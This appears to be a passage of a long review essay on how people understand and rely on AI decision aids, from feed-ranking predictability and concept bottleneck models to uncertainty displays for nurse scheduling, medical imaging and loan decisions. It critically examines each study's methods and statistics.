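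When people couldn't figure out how the algorithm worked, they relied on familiar ideas. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, views or something similar. Others wrongly suspected the posting date (19%) or party politics (17%). More than 50 people started with a simple theory and added features when practice questions contradicted it. Some ended up with a list such as views, retweets, date and mentions of Trump or Biden, without saying how these features combined. Such vague theories are hard to disprove but give little help in choosing between two posts.

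### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The conditions are sufficient almost by definition. If you think of the right idea, can hold it in mind, and apply it as the algorithm does, you will give the same answers as the algorithm. The theory is useful only if designers can tell in advance which algorithms meet the conditions.

The experiment tests the three conditions less independently than the preregistration suggests. Popowski and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, with a written justification for each, rather than asking outside judges. All five algorithms that met the conditions came from their earlier version of the study, so they already knew that people could predict them. They expected people to fail on every new algorithm.

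In the earlier version, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than chance, although the researchers had labelled it non-compact. The researchers found that many participants had succeeded by using other rules that happened to give the same answers. In a follow-up, they chose posts for which those rules gave different answers from the algorithm, and accuracy fell. They then left the algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because it was unclear whether an algorithm with two features counted as compact. This explanation is reasonable, but it means they removed a difficult case after seeing the result.

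Some rankings still overlapped with toxicity in the final experiment. A participant who always picked the less toxic post would have agreed with the ranking by writing quality 85% of the time. Unusually few people completely identified the writing-quality rule, so some of GPT-4o's apparent predictability may have come from toxicity. However, people correctly predicted the ranking by "achievement" less than 60% of the time, even though it agreed with low toxicity on 76% of pairs.

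The claim that every condition is necessary is better treated as a rule of thumb. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched the real rule weakly or not at all. Random swaps also limit the score directly. If, hypothetically, they reversed a fifth of the pairs, even someone who knew the rule couldn't expect to get more than 80% right. The researchers also admit that some of the non-compact rules were contrived. Real feeds probably lie between "most likes" and a formula that reverses itself when a post is toxic, and the experiment doesn't show where in that range people start to fail.

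Popowski and colleagues suggest how to make the test fairer. Researchers could ask one group of people which rules they would expect, have them rate the posts by hand, and use their answers to label the algorithms before a second group tries to predict the algorithms.

### What a good guesser may not know

Participants had to work out the rule for themselves, so the experiment doesn't compare complex models with readable ones. Most of the participants who failed on the pronoun algorithm would probably have succeeded if they had been told, "this feed puts posts with the most first-person pronouns first". Designers can often give people the idea they need just by stating it. The apartment experiments support this, since the people who saw the short formula predicted its output best.

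The theory may also apply less well outside feeds. The researchers tested only political posts, in fixed rankings that were the same for everyone. A language model that judges toxicity imitates something people already do, but a bank uses a model to estimate the risk of default because its officers can't do that reliably themselves. If the model were fully aligned with a loan officer's judgement, she could predict it easily but would learn little from it.

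People can also predict most of a model's answers without knowing when it fails. A hypothetical toxicity ranker might wrongly push down harmless posts written in one dialect, which make up 2% of all posts. A user who relies on the ordinary idea of toxicity could predict the other 98% of its decisions and never notice the discrimination. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people often need to understand a model's internals to detect its errors. They give the example of someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery, and who needs to know exactly which content the feed treats as acceptable.

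People can also predict a ranking correctly without knowing what causes a high rank. In the ranking by likes, choosing the post with more retweets, more replies or more views would have given the right answer every time. A participant could therefore score 100% while believing that the feed ranked posts by retweets. If she then asked her friends to retweet her post, its rank would not change.

This is a good reason to inspect the calculation itself, as Rudin recommends. When Twitter published parts of its code in 2023, the documentation gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. Users who saw only posts whose likes and replies rose together could hardly have worked that out.

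Publishing code doesn't always reveal the calculation, however. X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a model similar to X's chatbot Grok now estimates how likely a user is to like or share each post. X withheld the trained model, its training data and the weights for different kinds of interaction. Researchers told Engadget that nobody could audit the feed from the code X released. Users still posted long threads of advice based on it, and one thread, which said X would reward conversation, got more than 350,000 views.

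### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise between a readable calculation and a neural network. The network first detects concepts that have names, and a second, usually simple, part of the model makes the prediction from those concepts alone:

concepts = g(photograph)

species = f(concepts)

Here g is the neural network and f might be a short linear formula. If the network misses the stripes on a sparrow's chest, the user can switch "striped chest" on and see whether the predicted species changes. This is called an intervention.

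In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models with 363 people who looked for fraudulent emails and 342 who told two species of sparrow apart. They limited each model to six concepts to reduce cognitive load. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
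|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the prediction. On emails that the model had misclassified, however, people who could see the concepts but not change them scored 68%, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047).

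About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When the researchers left them out, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, a barely significant improvement over accuracy with the prediction alone (p = 0.049). But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another. Bogani and colleagues accept that motivation may explain part of the gain, but doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out inactive people made no difference with emails. That may only mean that motivation matters more when people examine unfamiliar birds.

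Participants used the controls sensibly. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. This suggests that they understood the individual concepts, but not necessarily how the model combined them.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven of them intervened to change the model's concept predictions, 93 times in total, but only 14 of these interventions changed its diagnosis. The interventions often made the concepts more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians would have.

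The doctors who intervened were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, although a study this small could easily miss a real benefit. In a second study with 104 lay people playing blackjack, seeing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but changing them made no significant difference.

By the standards of the feed experiment, each of these concepts may be available to a dermatologist, but 22 of them don't form one compact idea. If the model combines them differently from the doctor, it also isn't aligned with the doctor. Longer lists are probably worse. In one example from *Clarity* (2026), a model used 54 concepts to classify a picture of shrubland, and only 11 were correct. Another model used 20, of which 10 were correct.

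The names can also be misleading, because the step from photograph to concepts is still a black box. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that very few real datasets include concept labels, which makes these models hard to train and evaluate. The labels that do exist may be unreliable. In the bird dataset, they apply to whole species, so a sparrow photographed from behind can carry the label "striped chest". A network trained on such pictures might learn to recognize the species first and then report its usual features. The user would then see "striped chest" as a reason for the prediction, even though the network had inferred the stripes from the species. To avoid confusing their participants, Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

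## Nurse scheduling: when professionals misread the model's uncertainty

A birdwatcher can check a concept such as "striped chest" against the photograph, but a model's uncertainty is harder to check because it describes the prediction rather than the bird. Designers usually show uncertainty as a number or a shaded band and expect users to know what it means. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* with hospital staff, most of whom plan shifts as part of their job.

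Ward managers usually plan a month of shifts four to ten weeks ahead, before they know how many patients they will have or which staff will be ill. The researchers' prototype forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent for each shift over the next 30 days. It assumes that a nurse provides 480 minutes of care per shift, so 2,880 minutes of care would take six nurses. A dark line shows the forecast, and a lighter band around it shows the 95% prediction interval. The screen also highlights days that look overstaffed or understaffed.

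A second screen suggests changes to an existing plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Each suggestion can come with a short reason, like "reduction of overstaffing". The suggestions come from a rule-based program, although the researchers call them AI advice. The program looks for single changes that reduce a penalty for wrong staffing levels and broken working-time rules.

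Sixteen people at one hospital took part. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were registered nurses, who follow such plans but had less experience making them (2.5). Everyone used three versions of the forecast screen: one without the band, one with the band and a note on how to read it, and one that added a chart comparing last month's forecasts with what had happened. The order of the first two was random, and the third always came last. Everyone also saw the advice screen with and without reasons, in random order. They thought aloud as they worked and wore eye-tracking glasses.

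### Height instead of width

Suppose a manager has planned seven nurses for each of three late shifts. (These numbers are invented.)

| Day | Forecast of nurses needed | 95% interval | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 8 to 10 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 3 to 9 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 |

The width of the band shows the uncertainty, so Tuesday's forecast, which has the widest band, is the least certain, and Monday's, which has the narrowest, is the most certain. Participants often looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead. By that reading, Monday would seem the least certain because its band reaches 10, and Wednesday the most certain because its band goes down to 2. One participant picked a day as the most uncertain because the band peaked there.

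The researchers asked five questions about the late shifts from 10 to 20 March and scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the days a person named that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct days that the person named. If the right answer is 14 March and someone names the 14th and the 16th, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

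| Average F1 | No band | Band and note | Band, note and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Days when the care forecast is most certain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days when the absence forecast is least certain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

People could read the forecasts, and adding the band didn't make them significantly worse at it. They did best on the days that needed action, which the screen already highlighted. They did much worse on the questions about uncertainty. For the last question, the published averages and standard deviations are consistent with only seven of the 16 people finding the right day when they had the band and note, and six of those seven also naming a wrong one.

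With the past forecasts on screen, average recall on that question rose from 0.44 to 0.75. This was the only significant difference among 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Practice could also explain it, since everyone used this version last. The past forecasts don't show which future day has the widest band, and the score fell on the other uncertainty question.

The note behind the info button included the sentence "The wider the area, the more uncertain the forecast." Every version with a band also had the note, so the experiment can't show how much the note helped. Some people still misread the band after reading the note, and one participant repeated part of it aloud and then called it a little difficult. The note gave no example, and Rollwagen and colleagues recommend adding one. They also cite earlier studies in which people understood prediction intervals without instruction,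 so the misreadings may be specific to this chart or these readers.

However, a manager who looks at the top of the band isn't necessarily being careless. In the invented example, she will almost certainly be short of staff on Monday, and seven nurses are enough on Wednesday even at the top of the range. On Tuesday, the forecast of six looks safe, but she could end up two nurses short. To see this, she has to compare the top of the band with the number of nurses she has planned, because the width alone wouldn't tell her. The questions tested whether people could read uncertainty, not whether they would staff the right days.

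### Less confident, but for what reason?

After using each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it (p = 0.006). With past forecasts added, it was 4.44, which didn't differ significantly from either. Ratings of practical usability, on a scale from −3 to 3, fell from 1.56 to 1.12 with the band, but neither this nor any other questionnaire difference was significant. In the interviews, 23 of 44 comments about the band or its note were negative and five were positive.

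Lower confidence can be an improvement. In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, Subramanian et al. (2023) gave people recommendations about animals and plants. Those who knew more about the subject became appropriately less confident when they also received uncertainty information. A ward manager who reads Tuesday's band correctly should likewise feel less sure that seven nurses will be enough.

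In the nurse study, though, most people couldn't read the band, so the drop in confidence looks more like confusion about the chart than doubt about the forecast. Confidence wasn't significantly related to how well people answered the questions (p = 0.232). Participants also didn't make new staffing plans from the forecasts, so we can't tell whether the less confident managers would have planned better.

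*Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has a more encouraging result that is ambiguous in the same way. In the study, 17 lay people estimated house prices with an interactive chart, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and their uncertainty. According to Rollwagen and colleagues' summary, seeing the uncertainty led people to reason more deliberately and rely less on the model. The forcing designs in the meal experiment had a similar effect. But a confusing chart could also slow people down and make them rely less on the model, and a qualitative study of 17 people can't show how often the extra thought improved the estimates.

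### Reasons that people liked but didn't act on

Participants responded much better to the short reasons for shift changes than to the band. Eleven found the reasons meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted about as many suggestions with reasons as without (an average of 4.50 and 4.44 out of six), and their confidence hardly changed (5.75 with reasons and 5.69 without). Some hadn't noticed the reasons, and others thought there was too much text.

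The researchers report eye tracking only for the advice screens. When the screen showed reasons, people spent a median of 24% of their viewing time on the advice and 64% on the shift plan, compared with 19% and 71% without reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the reasons replaced independent checking, and compare them to "placebic" explanations, which reassure people regardless of what they contain.

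That may be right, but extra text also takes time to read, which leaves a smaller share of time for the rest of the screen. The total time spent on the shift plan didn't reliably change. The researchers also counted only how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they accepted the right ones, so the experiment can't show whether people got worse at checking them.

The study has other limits. The researchers drew the 95% intervals by hand to suit the questions, so nobody can test how often the true demand falls inside them. Sixteen people from one hospital are too few to detect modest effects, and the invented ward didn't always match the participants' own wards or rules. Four researchers independently sorted the interview comments into themes, but they didn't agree well enough to meet their own standard, even after revising the themes. They settled the differences together, so the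 counts of positive and negative comments are rough.

Four of the six authors work for the company XITASO, and the team was testing its own prototype. This is more of a concern for the favourable comments about the reasons than for the unflattering results for the band.

### "In 100 samples like this"

People might use uncertainty better if designers replaced the band with a more familiar format. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared several formats by having 50 lay people judge whether skin lesions were cancerous. Participants gave an answer for each of 15 images, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on 12 of the images.

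One group saw no confidence figure. A second saw the network's raw confidence, which averaged 88% even though the network was right on only 80% of the images. A third saw a calibrated figure. When a model is calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. The researchers adjusted the raw figures to match the network's record on other images, which lowered the average to 80%.

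The last group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For an answer with 72% confidence, they read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those would really be benign. The researchers multiplied 72% by 72%, but a classifier that always picks the more likely answer would call all 100 such images benign and be correct for about 72 of them. "About 72 of 100 images like this are benign" would have been shorter and more accurate.

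Even so, only the people who saw frequencies were significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher.

| Display | Did switching follow the AI's confidence? | Switches when the AI was wrong and the person had disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence figure | No (p = 0.616) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No (p = 0.968) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No (p = 0.796) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
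| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The result for frequencies comes from about 100 disagreements among roughly 13 people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-value probably makes the finding look more certain than it is. People who saw frequencies didn't rate their understanding of the uncertainty significantly higher than people who saw percentages did.

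The frequency format also helped when a person and the AI had made the same mistake. People who saw frequencies became slightly less confident, while those who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

But the format didn't significantly reduce how often people switched to wrong answers (p = 0.722). The AI's raw confidence on its three mistakes, which was 94%, 82% and 64%, helps explain why. In the 94% case, it classified a cancer as benign, although 86% of participants had recognized the cancer before seeing the AI's answer. Participants who trusted that score had good reason to switch. A clearer format can make people pay more attention to the confidence estimate, but that helps only if the estimate is low when the model is wrong.

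*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which people made better decisions when predictions came with calibrated uncertainty estimates than when they saw predictions alone. The benefit held for several ways of displaying the uncertainty. This suggests that the format matters less when the estimates are good, although neither experiment involved a professional reading a month of forecasts.

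People also need a way to judge whether the estimates are good. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed 100 people a map of the handwritten digits on which a model was certain or uncertain, with some examples. This group was no more satisfied with the explanation than 96 others who saw only accuracy percentages (p = 0.248), and the map's background colours confused some of the people who saw it.

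Asked what they had based their trust on, 36 of the 85 people who answered said they had looked at how many points were uncertain. Another 29 had looked at whether the labels made sense for the example images. The second approach is better, because a digit that the model marks as uncertain should be hard to read. Someone who only counts uncertain points will prefer a model that marks fewer points as uncertain, even if that model is overconfident.

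### Doubt in words

Large language models can express doubt in ordinary language, so the user has no chart to misread. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, reports that models in use rarely hedge unless prompted and tend to be strongly overconfident when they state their confidence. It also cites experiments that link these misleading statements to greater reliance and more errors.

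*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a kind of doubt that a user can often resolve. In a puzzle task, a helper tells an AI worker which piece to use. If the helper says "the blue one" and there are two blue pieces, the worker should say so or ask which one. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are OpenAI models that can process images. When asked to put probabilities on the possible pieces, the models gave probabilities that were better calibrated than the raw ones from their calculations, especially for vague instructions. But they seldom asked for clarification on their own.

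In an exploratory study with 210 people, hedging by the AI affected how confident it seemed and what people decided. So did seeing the worker's board or a description of the piece it had chosen. Hedges helped only if they came at the right moments. Hedges timed by the model's own stated uncertainty could do more harm than good.

Better calibration doesn't prevent this. A model's confidence can be right on average but still be low for pieces it chose correctly and high for some it got wrong. "I'm not sure" is easy to understand, unlike a percentage, but it is just as misleading when attached to a correct answer.

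### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Nine of the 16 hospital staff wanted explanations of the forecasts, and one wondered why absences seemed predictable on some days and not on others. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to answer this kind of question for medical predictions.

Their neural network condenses a patient's data into a short internal summary and makes its prediction from that. A second network tries to rebuild the original data from the same summary. It usually does this well for patients like those in the training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar case. The method then weights each input's error by how important the input was to the prediction:

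uncertainty = sum of (rebuilding error × importance) over all inputs

In an invented example, smoking has an error of 0.8 and an importance of 0.6, while diet has an error of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1. Each factor's error is multiplied by its importance, so smoking adds 0.48 to the uncertainty and diet only 0.09, because the prediction hardly depends on diet. These separate contributions serve as the explanation.

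In the researchers' own example, the model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old smoker, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which smoking contributes 0.48. An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking wasn't enough and that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. This is a sensible next step, but it came from the oncologist's medical knowledge. The 0.48 shows only that the model relied on the smoking entry and rebuilt it poorly, not that a more detailed entry would make the prediction more certain.

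Wang and colleagues tested the explanations with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on the other three. When the experts saw only the prediction and an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody judged the images without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced such mistakes. Half of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, which an expert might reasonably have believed.

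The experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. They generally became more confident in the correct predictions and less confident in the wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for the wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of those 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in the wrong answer. In all four, the expert said this was because the model's sources of uncertainty matched their own. They seem to have taken this match as a sign that the model had classified the image correctly.

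Confident mistakes like these were rarer in the researchers' technical tests than in the survey. When a correct and an incorrect blood-cell prediction are picked at random, the incorrect one has the higher uncertainty about 93% of the time. But a doctor can't tell from the screen whether a prediction is one of the exceptions.

### What to do on a doubtful Tuesday

The nurses' main mistake was confusing height with width, a format problem that a designer could probably fix with a different display or a worked example. Clearer wording can't fix the skin-cancer AI's 94% confidence in a wrong answer, because the problem is in the estimate. One hospital participant raised a third problem by asking, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Even a manager who correctly reads an accurate interval may not know.

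Another participant would plan extra staff on days when absences are hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest building such responses into the display, so that it shows a specific recommended step when uncertainty passes a threshold. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, take a more educational approach and add guidance about what people and AI can each do. They note that familiarity and Need for Cognition can affect how well people and AI perform together, so the same guidance may not suit everyone.

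For the ward, a designer could replace the band with an answer to the manager's actual question. Tuesday's forecast is six nurses, with an interval from three to nine. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.5, and the chance that the shift needs more than seven nurses' worth of care is about 26%. The screen could say, "on about one in four days like this, seven nurses won't be enough". Putting another nurse on standby is then worthwhile if

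chance of a shortage × cost of a shortage > cost of standby

At a 26% chance of a shortage, standby is worthwhile if a shortage would be more than about four times as bad as the expense of standby. The hospital has to decide how bad one would be, because the forecast doesn't measure that. The hospital also has to check the intervals against past shifts. If Tuesday's interval should be twice as wide, the chance of a shortage is about 37%, and a manager who followed the screen's advice perfectly would still call in extra staff too rarely.

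## Breast scans and loans: how detail and confidence affect workload

The nurses' forecast showed uncertainty as a band, which many of the hospital staff misread. A percentage is easier to read, so it shows more clearly how people respond to a model's confidence. In two experiments, people saw such percentages along with explanations and reported how hard they found the work. Clinicians looked for breast cancer in ultrasound images in one experiment, and lay people decided on loan applications in the other.

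### Ultrasound images with more and more detail

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) and *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) evidently describe the same experiment, since the participants and baseline figures match. The 28 clinicians were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others, such as breast surgeons. They averaged about nine years' experience, and roughly 65% had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer.

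They classified each image as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone and then ten at each of four levels of AI support. They rated how much they agreed with and trusted each AI suggestion, and gave their own diagnosis when they disagreed. After each set of ten, they answered two questions about mental demand and stress, adapted from the NASA-TLX.

| Level | What the AI showed | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress | Time per image (level 1 = 100) |
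|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested diagnosis | 74% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 100 |
| 2 | Also a probability for each diagnosis | 74% | 2.98 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 121 |
| 3 | Also the tumour's location | 66%* | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.46* | 103 |
| 4 | Also high- and low-confidence areas within the location | 67%* | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 155* |

(The averages come from the published coefficients. An asterisk marks a significant difference from level 1. The ratings of demand and stress appear to run from 0 to 4.)

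Clinicians were significantly more accurate at every level of detail than they had been without the AI. Adding detail to the bare suggestion didn't help, and accuracy was about seven points lower at levels 3 and 4 than at level 1. At level 4, clinicians also took 55% longer and found the AI's suggestions harder to understand (2.71 against 3.18, p = 0.013).

Stress rose significantly only at level 3, and mental demand hardly changed, so the workload ratings don't show a simple overload. Rezaeian and colleagues' 2025 table shows a slight, non-significant decrease in mental demand at level 4, although they write in their discussion that it increased. They also conclude that confidence scores raised stress, although the increase at level 2, where the scores first appeared, wasn't significant. The longer times at level 4 might reflect extra effort, as the 2024 paper suggests, or just more care.

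### The same order for everyone

All 28 clinicians started without AI and then went through levels 1 to 4 in order, so we can't separate the effect of each level from the effect of its position. Practice should make people faster and more accurate, which could explain part of the improvement over working without AI. Practice could also hide an increase in mental demand at the later levels. Fatigue would have the opposite effects, and by level 4 everyone had already judged 40 images.

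The images are another possible cause. The papers don't report whether the sets were equally difficult, and they give only the AI's overall accuracy, 81%. When a clinician agreed with the AI, the researchers scored the AI's answer as hers. One extra AI mistake in a set of ten could therefore lower the clinicians' average by several points, about the size of the drop at levels 3 and 4.

Randomly assigning both the images and the order would have dealt with most of this. Without that randomization, the experiment is a reason to test detailed displays before using them, but weak evidence that the detail itself caused the mistakes.

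### What the percentages did

For levels 2 to 4, the researchers also grouped the images by the AI's highest probability, calling its confidence high at 90% or above and low otherwise. They compared both groups with level 1, where clinicians saw no percentage.

When confidence was low, clinicians trusted the suggestion less (p = 0.023), agreed with it less (p = 0.005) and took about 50% longer (p = 0.009). High confidence had no significant effect on any of these, although the 2025 abstract says it substantially increased trust.

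The accuracy results probably contain a misprint that swaps two entries. According to the table, high confidence lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which was significant (p = 0.020), while low confidence lowered it by 8.7 points, which was not (p = 0.675). Both estimates use the same comparison images and should be about equally noisy, so the larger drop should be the significant one.

The 8.7-point drop in accuracy probably occurred on the images with high confidence. The results for trust and agreement imply that about 56% of the images had low confidence. Given that share, the average drop across levels 2 to 4 should be 4.7 points if the larger drop occurred with high confidence, and 5.5 points if it occurred with low confidence. The accuracy figures for the separate levels give an average of 4.5 points, which is closer to the first.

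That would fit the researchers' explanation that clinicians relied too much on confident suggestions. But the papers don't report how often those suggestions were wrong. The high-confidence images also differed from the comparison images and came later in the experiment, so overreliance is only one possible explanation.

### Loans with a confidence score

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, controlled when the AI was wrong. They asked 288 people, most with little or no experience of lending, to accept or reject real loan applications with 11 features each. The AI was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Participants practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided on eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

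The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the screen. One had no AI. Another showed the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four added an explanation:

- three similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a SHAP chart of how much each feature counted for or against the prediction
- a rule, such as "if the applicant has a good credit history and a high income, accept"
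- three counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the application that would have led to the opposite prediction

Each rule also came with two percentages, its coverage and its precision. In an invented example, a rule applies to 40 of 200 applications, and the AI accepts 38 of those 40. The rule's coverage is 20% (40 of 200) and its precision is 95% (38 of 40). A reader who mistakes the 20% for the rule's precision might think the rule is nearly useless.

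The AI's confidence score is also easy to misread. Cau and Spano calculated it from the uncertainty in the forest's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100, so it isn't the probability that the AI is right. Low scores ranged from 9% to 43% and high ones from 68% to 85%. A model that chooses the more likely of two answers gives its choice a probability of at least 50%, but a user who sees "20% confidence" could easily conclude that the AI is probably wrong.

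High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4 (p < 0.01). It also lowered the reported difficulty of a decision by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p < 0.01). Cau and Spano used this single rating as their measure of cognitive load.

The scores may not have caused all of this. A model tends to be confident about clear-cut applications, and people may find those easier whatever score they see. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to show different people the same application with different scores.

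### When the confident model was wrong

The researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes. In the main session, the AI was right on only five of the eight loans, although its stated accuracy was 83%. The table shows average results for the 240 people who had help from the AI.

| AI's prediction | Number of loans | Followed the AI | Decided correctly | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
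| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 88% | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 57% | 3.8 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 28% | 3.5 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 21% | 3.4 |

When the AI was confident and wrong, about four in five participants followed it. They found these decisions almost as easy as the ones where it was confident and right. The practice loans had contained the same mix of right and wrong predictions, so participants had already received feedback on confident mistakes.

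Low confidence scores made people more cautious but no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They rejected 43% of the correct predictions with low scores, and mostly followed the one wrong prediction with a low score. The latter result comes from a single loan, and something in the application may have made the wrong answer look plausible.

Overall, people using the AI decided correctly about 52% of the time, compared with the 62.5% they would have reached by following every prediction. They were slightly more accurate on high-confidence loans (54%) than on low-confidence ones (50%), and in their statistical model, Cau and Spano found a significant benefit of high confidence (p < 0.01).

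The participants were not entirely to blame for these errors, because the AI was less accurate on the high-confidence loans in this selection (two of four right) than on the low-confidence ones (three of four). Responding to confidence in the same way would work better with a model whose confident predictions are usually right. The experiment shows how people respond to confidence, but a bank can't use its error rates to predict how often its own staff would make mistakes.

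### Which explanations helped

The researchers expected SHAP charts to improve accuracy most. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The effect of SHAP charts didn't meet it (p = 0.035), and the effect of counterfactuals narrowly missed it (p = 0.015).

A later analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. If wrong predictions are the baseline, as the description implies, the coefficients suggest instead that counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. On that assumption, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by e^0.87, or about 2.4, when the AI was wrong. When it was right, the factor was e^(0.87 − 0.84), or about 1.03, which is practically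 no change.

People found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts (p = 0.015). This result is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it. It is plausible, though, because someone who sees that a trivial change would reverse the decision has a reason to doubt the decision.

Among people who saw explanations, Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.78) or to how easy they found the decisions (p = 0.47). High and low scorers both said that the application had mattered most to them, then the explanation, then the information about the AI. In the meal experiment, by contrast, some benefits of forcing appeared mainly among high scorers.

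Cau and Spano suggest that loans with 11 features may have been too demanding for the trait to matter, or that the trait doesn't reliably predict decisions made with AI. They also criticize the usual method of splitting participants at the median, which they used themselves, because it puts two people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups if the median falls between them.

### Chest X-rays and mental efficiency

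In both experiments, people could try to judge each case on their own. Explanations seemed to save much more work in another experiment, where participants could hardly do the task without them.

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. The students decided whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each student judged one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, in random order, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

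| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 s | −0.34 |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 s | −0.15 |
| What change would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 s | −0.11 |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 s | −0.08 |
| Why the model gave this result | 2 | 87% | 35 s | 0.34 |
| Why it didn't give the other result | 3 | 81% | 39 s | 0.23 |

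The "why" explanation outlined the part of the X-ray that mattered to the model's classification. It took the least effort and time and gave the best accuracy. A general account of how the model works was little better than no explanation, perhaps because it didn't help with the patient at hand.

Mental efficiency combines the three measures. Herm adapted it from research on teaching, where a positive value means that people performed better than their effort would lead one to expect:

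mental efficiency = (performance × speed − effort) / √2

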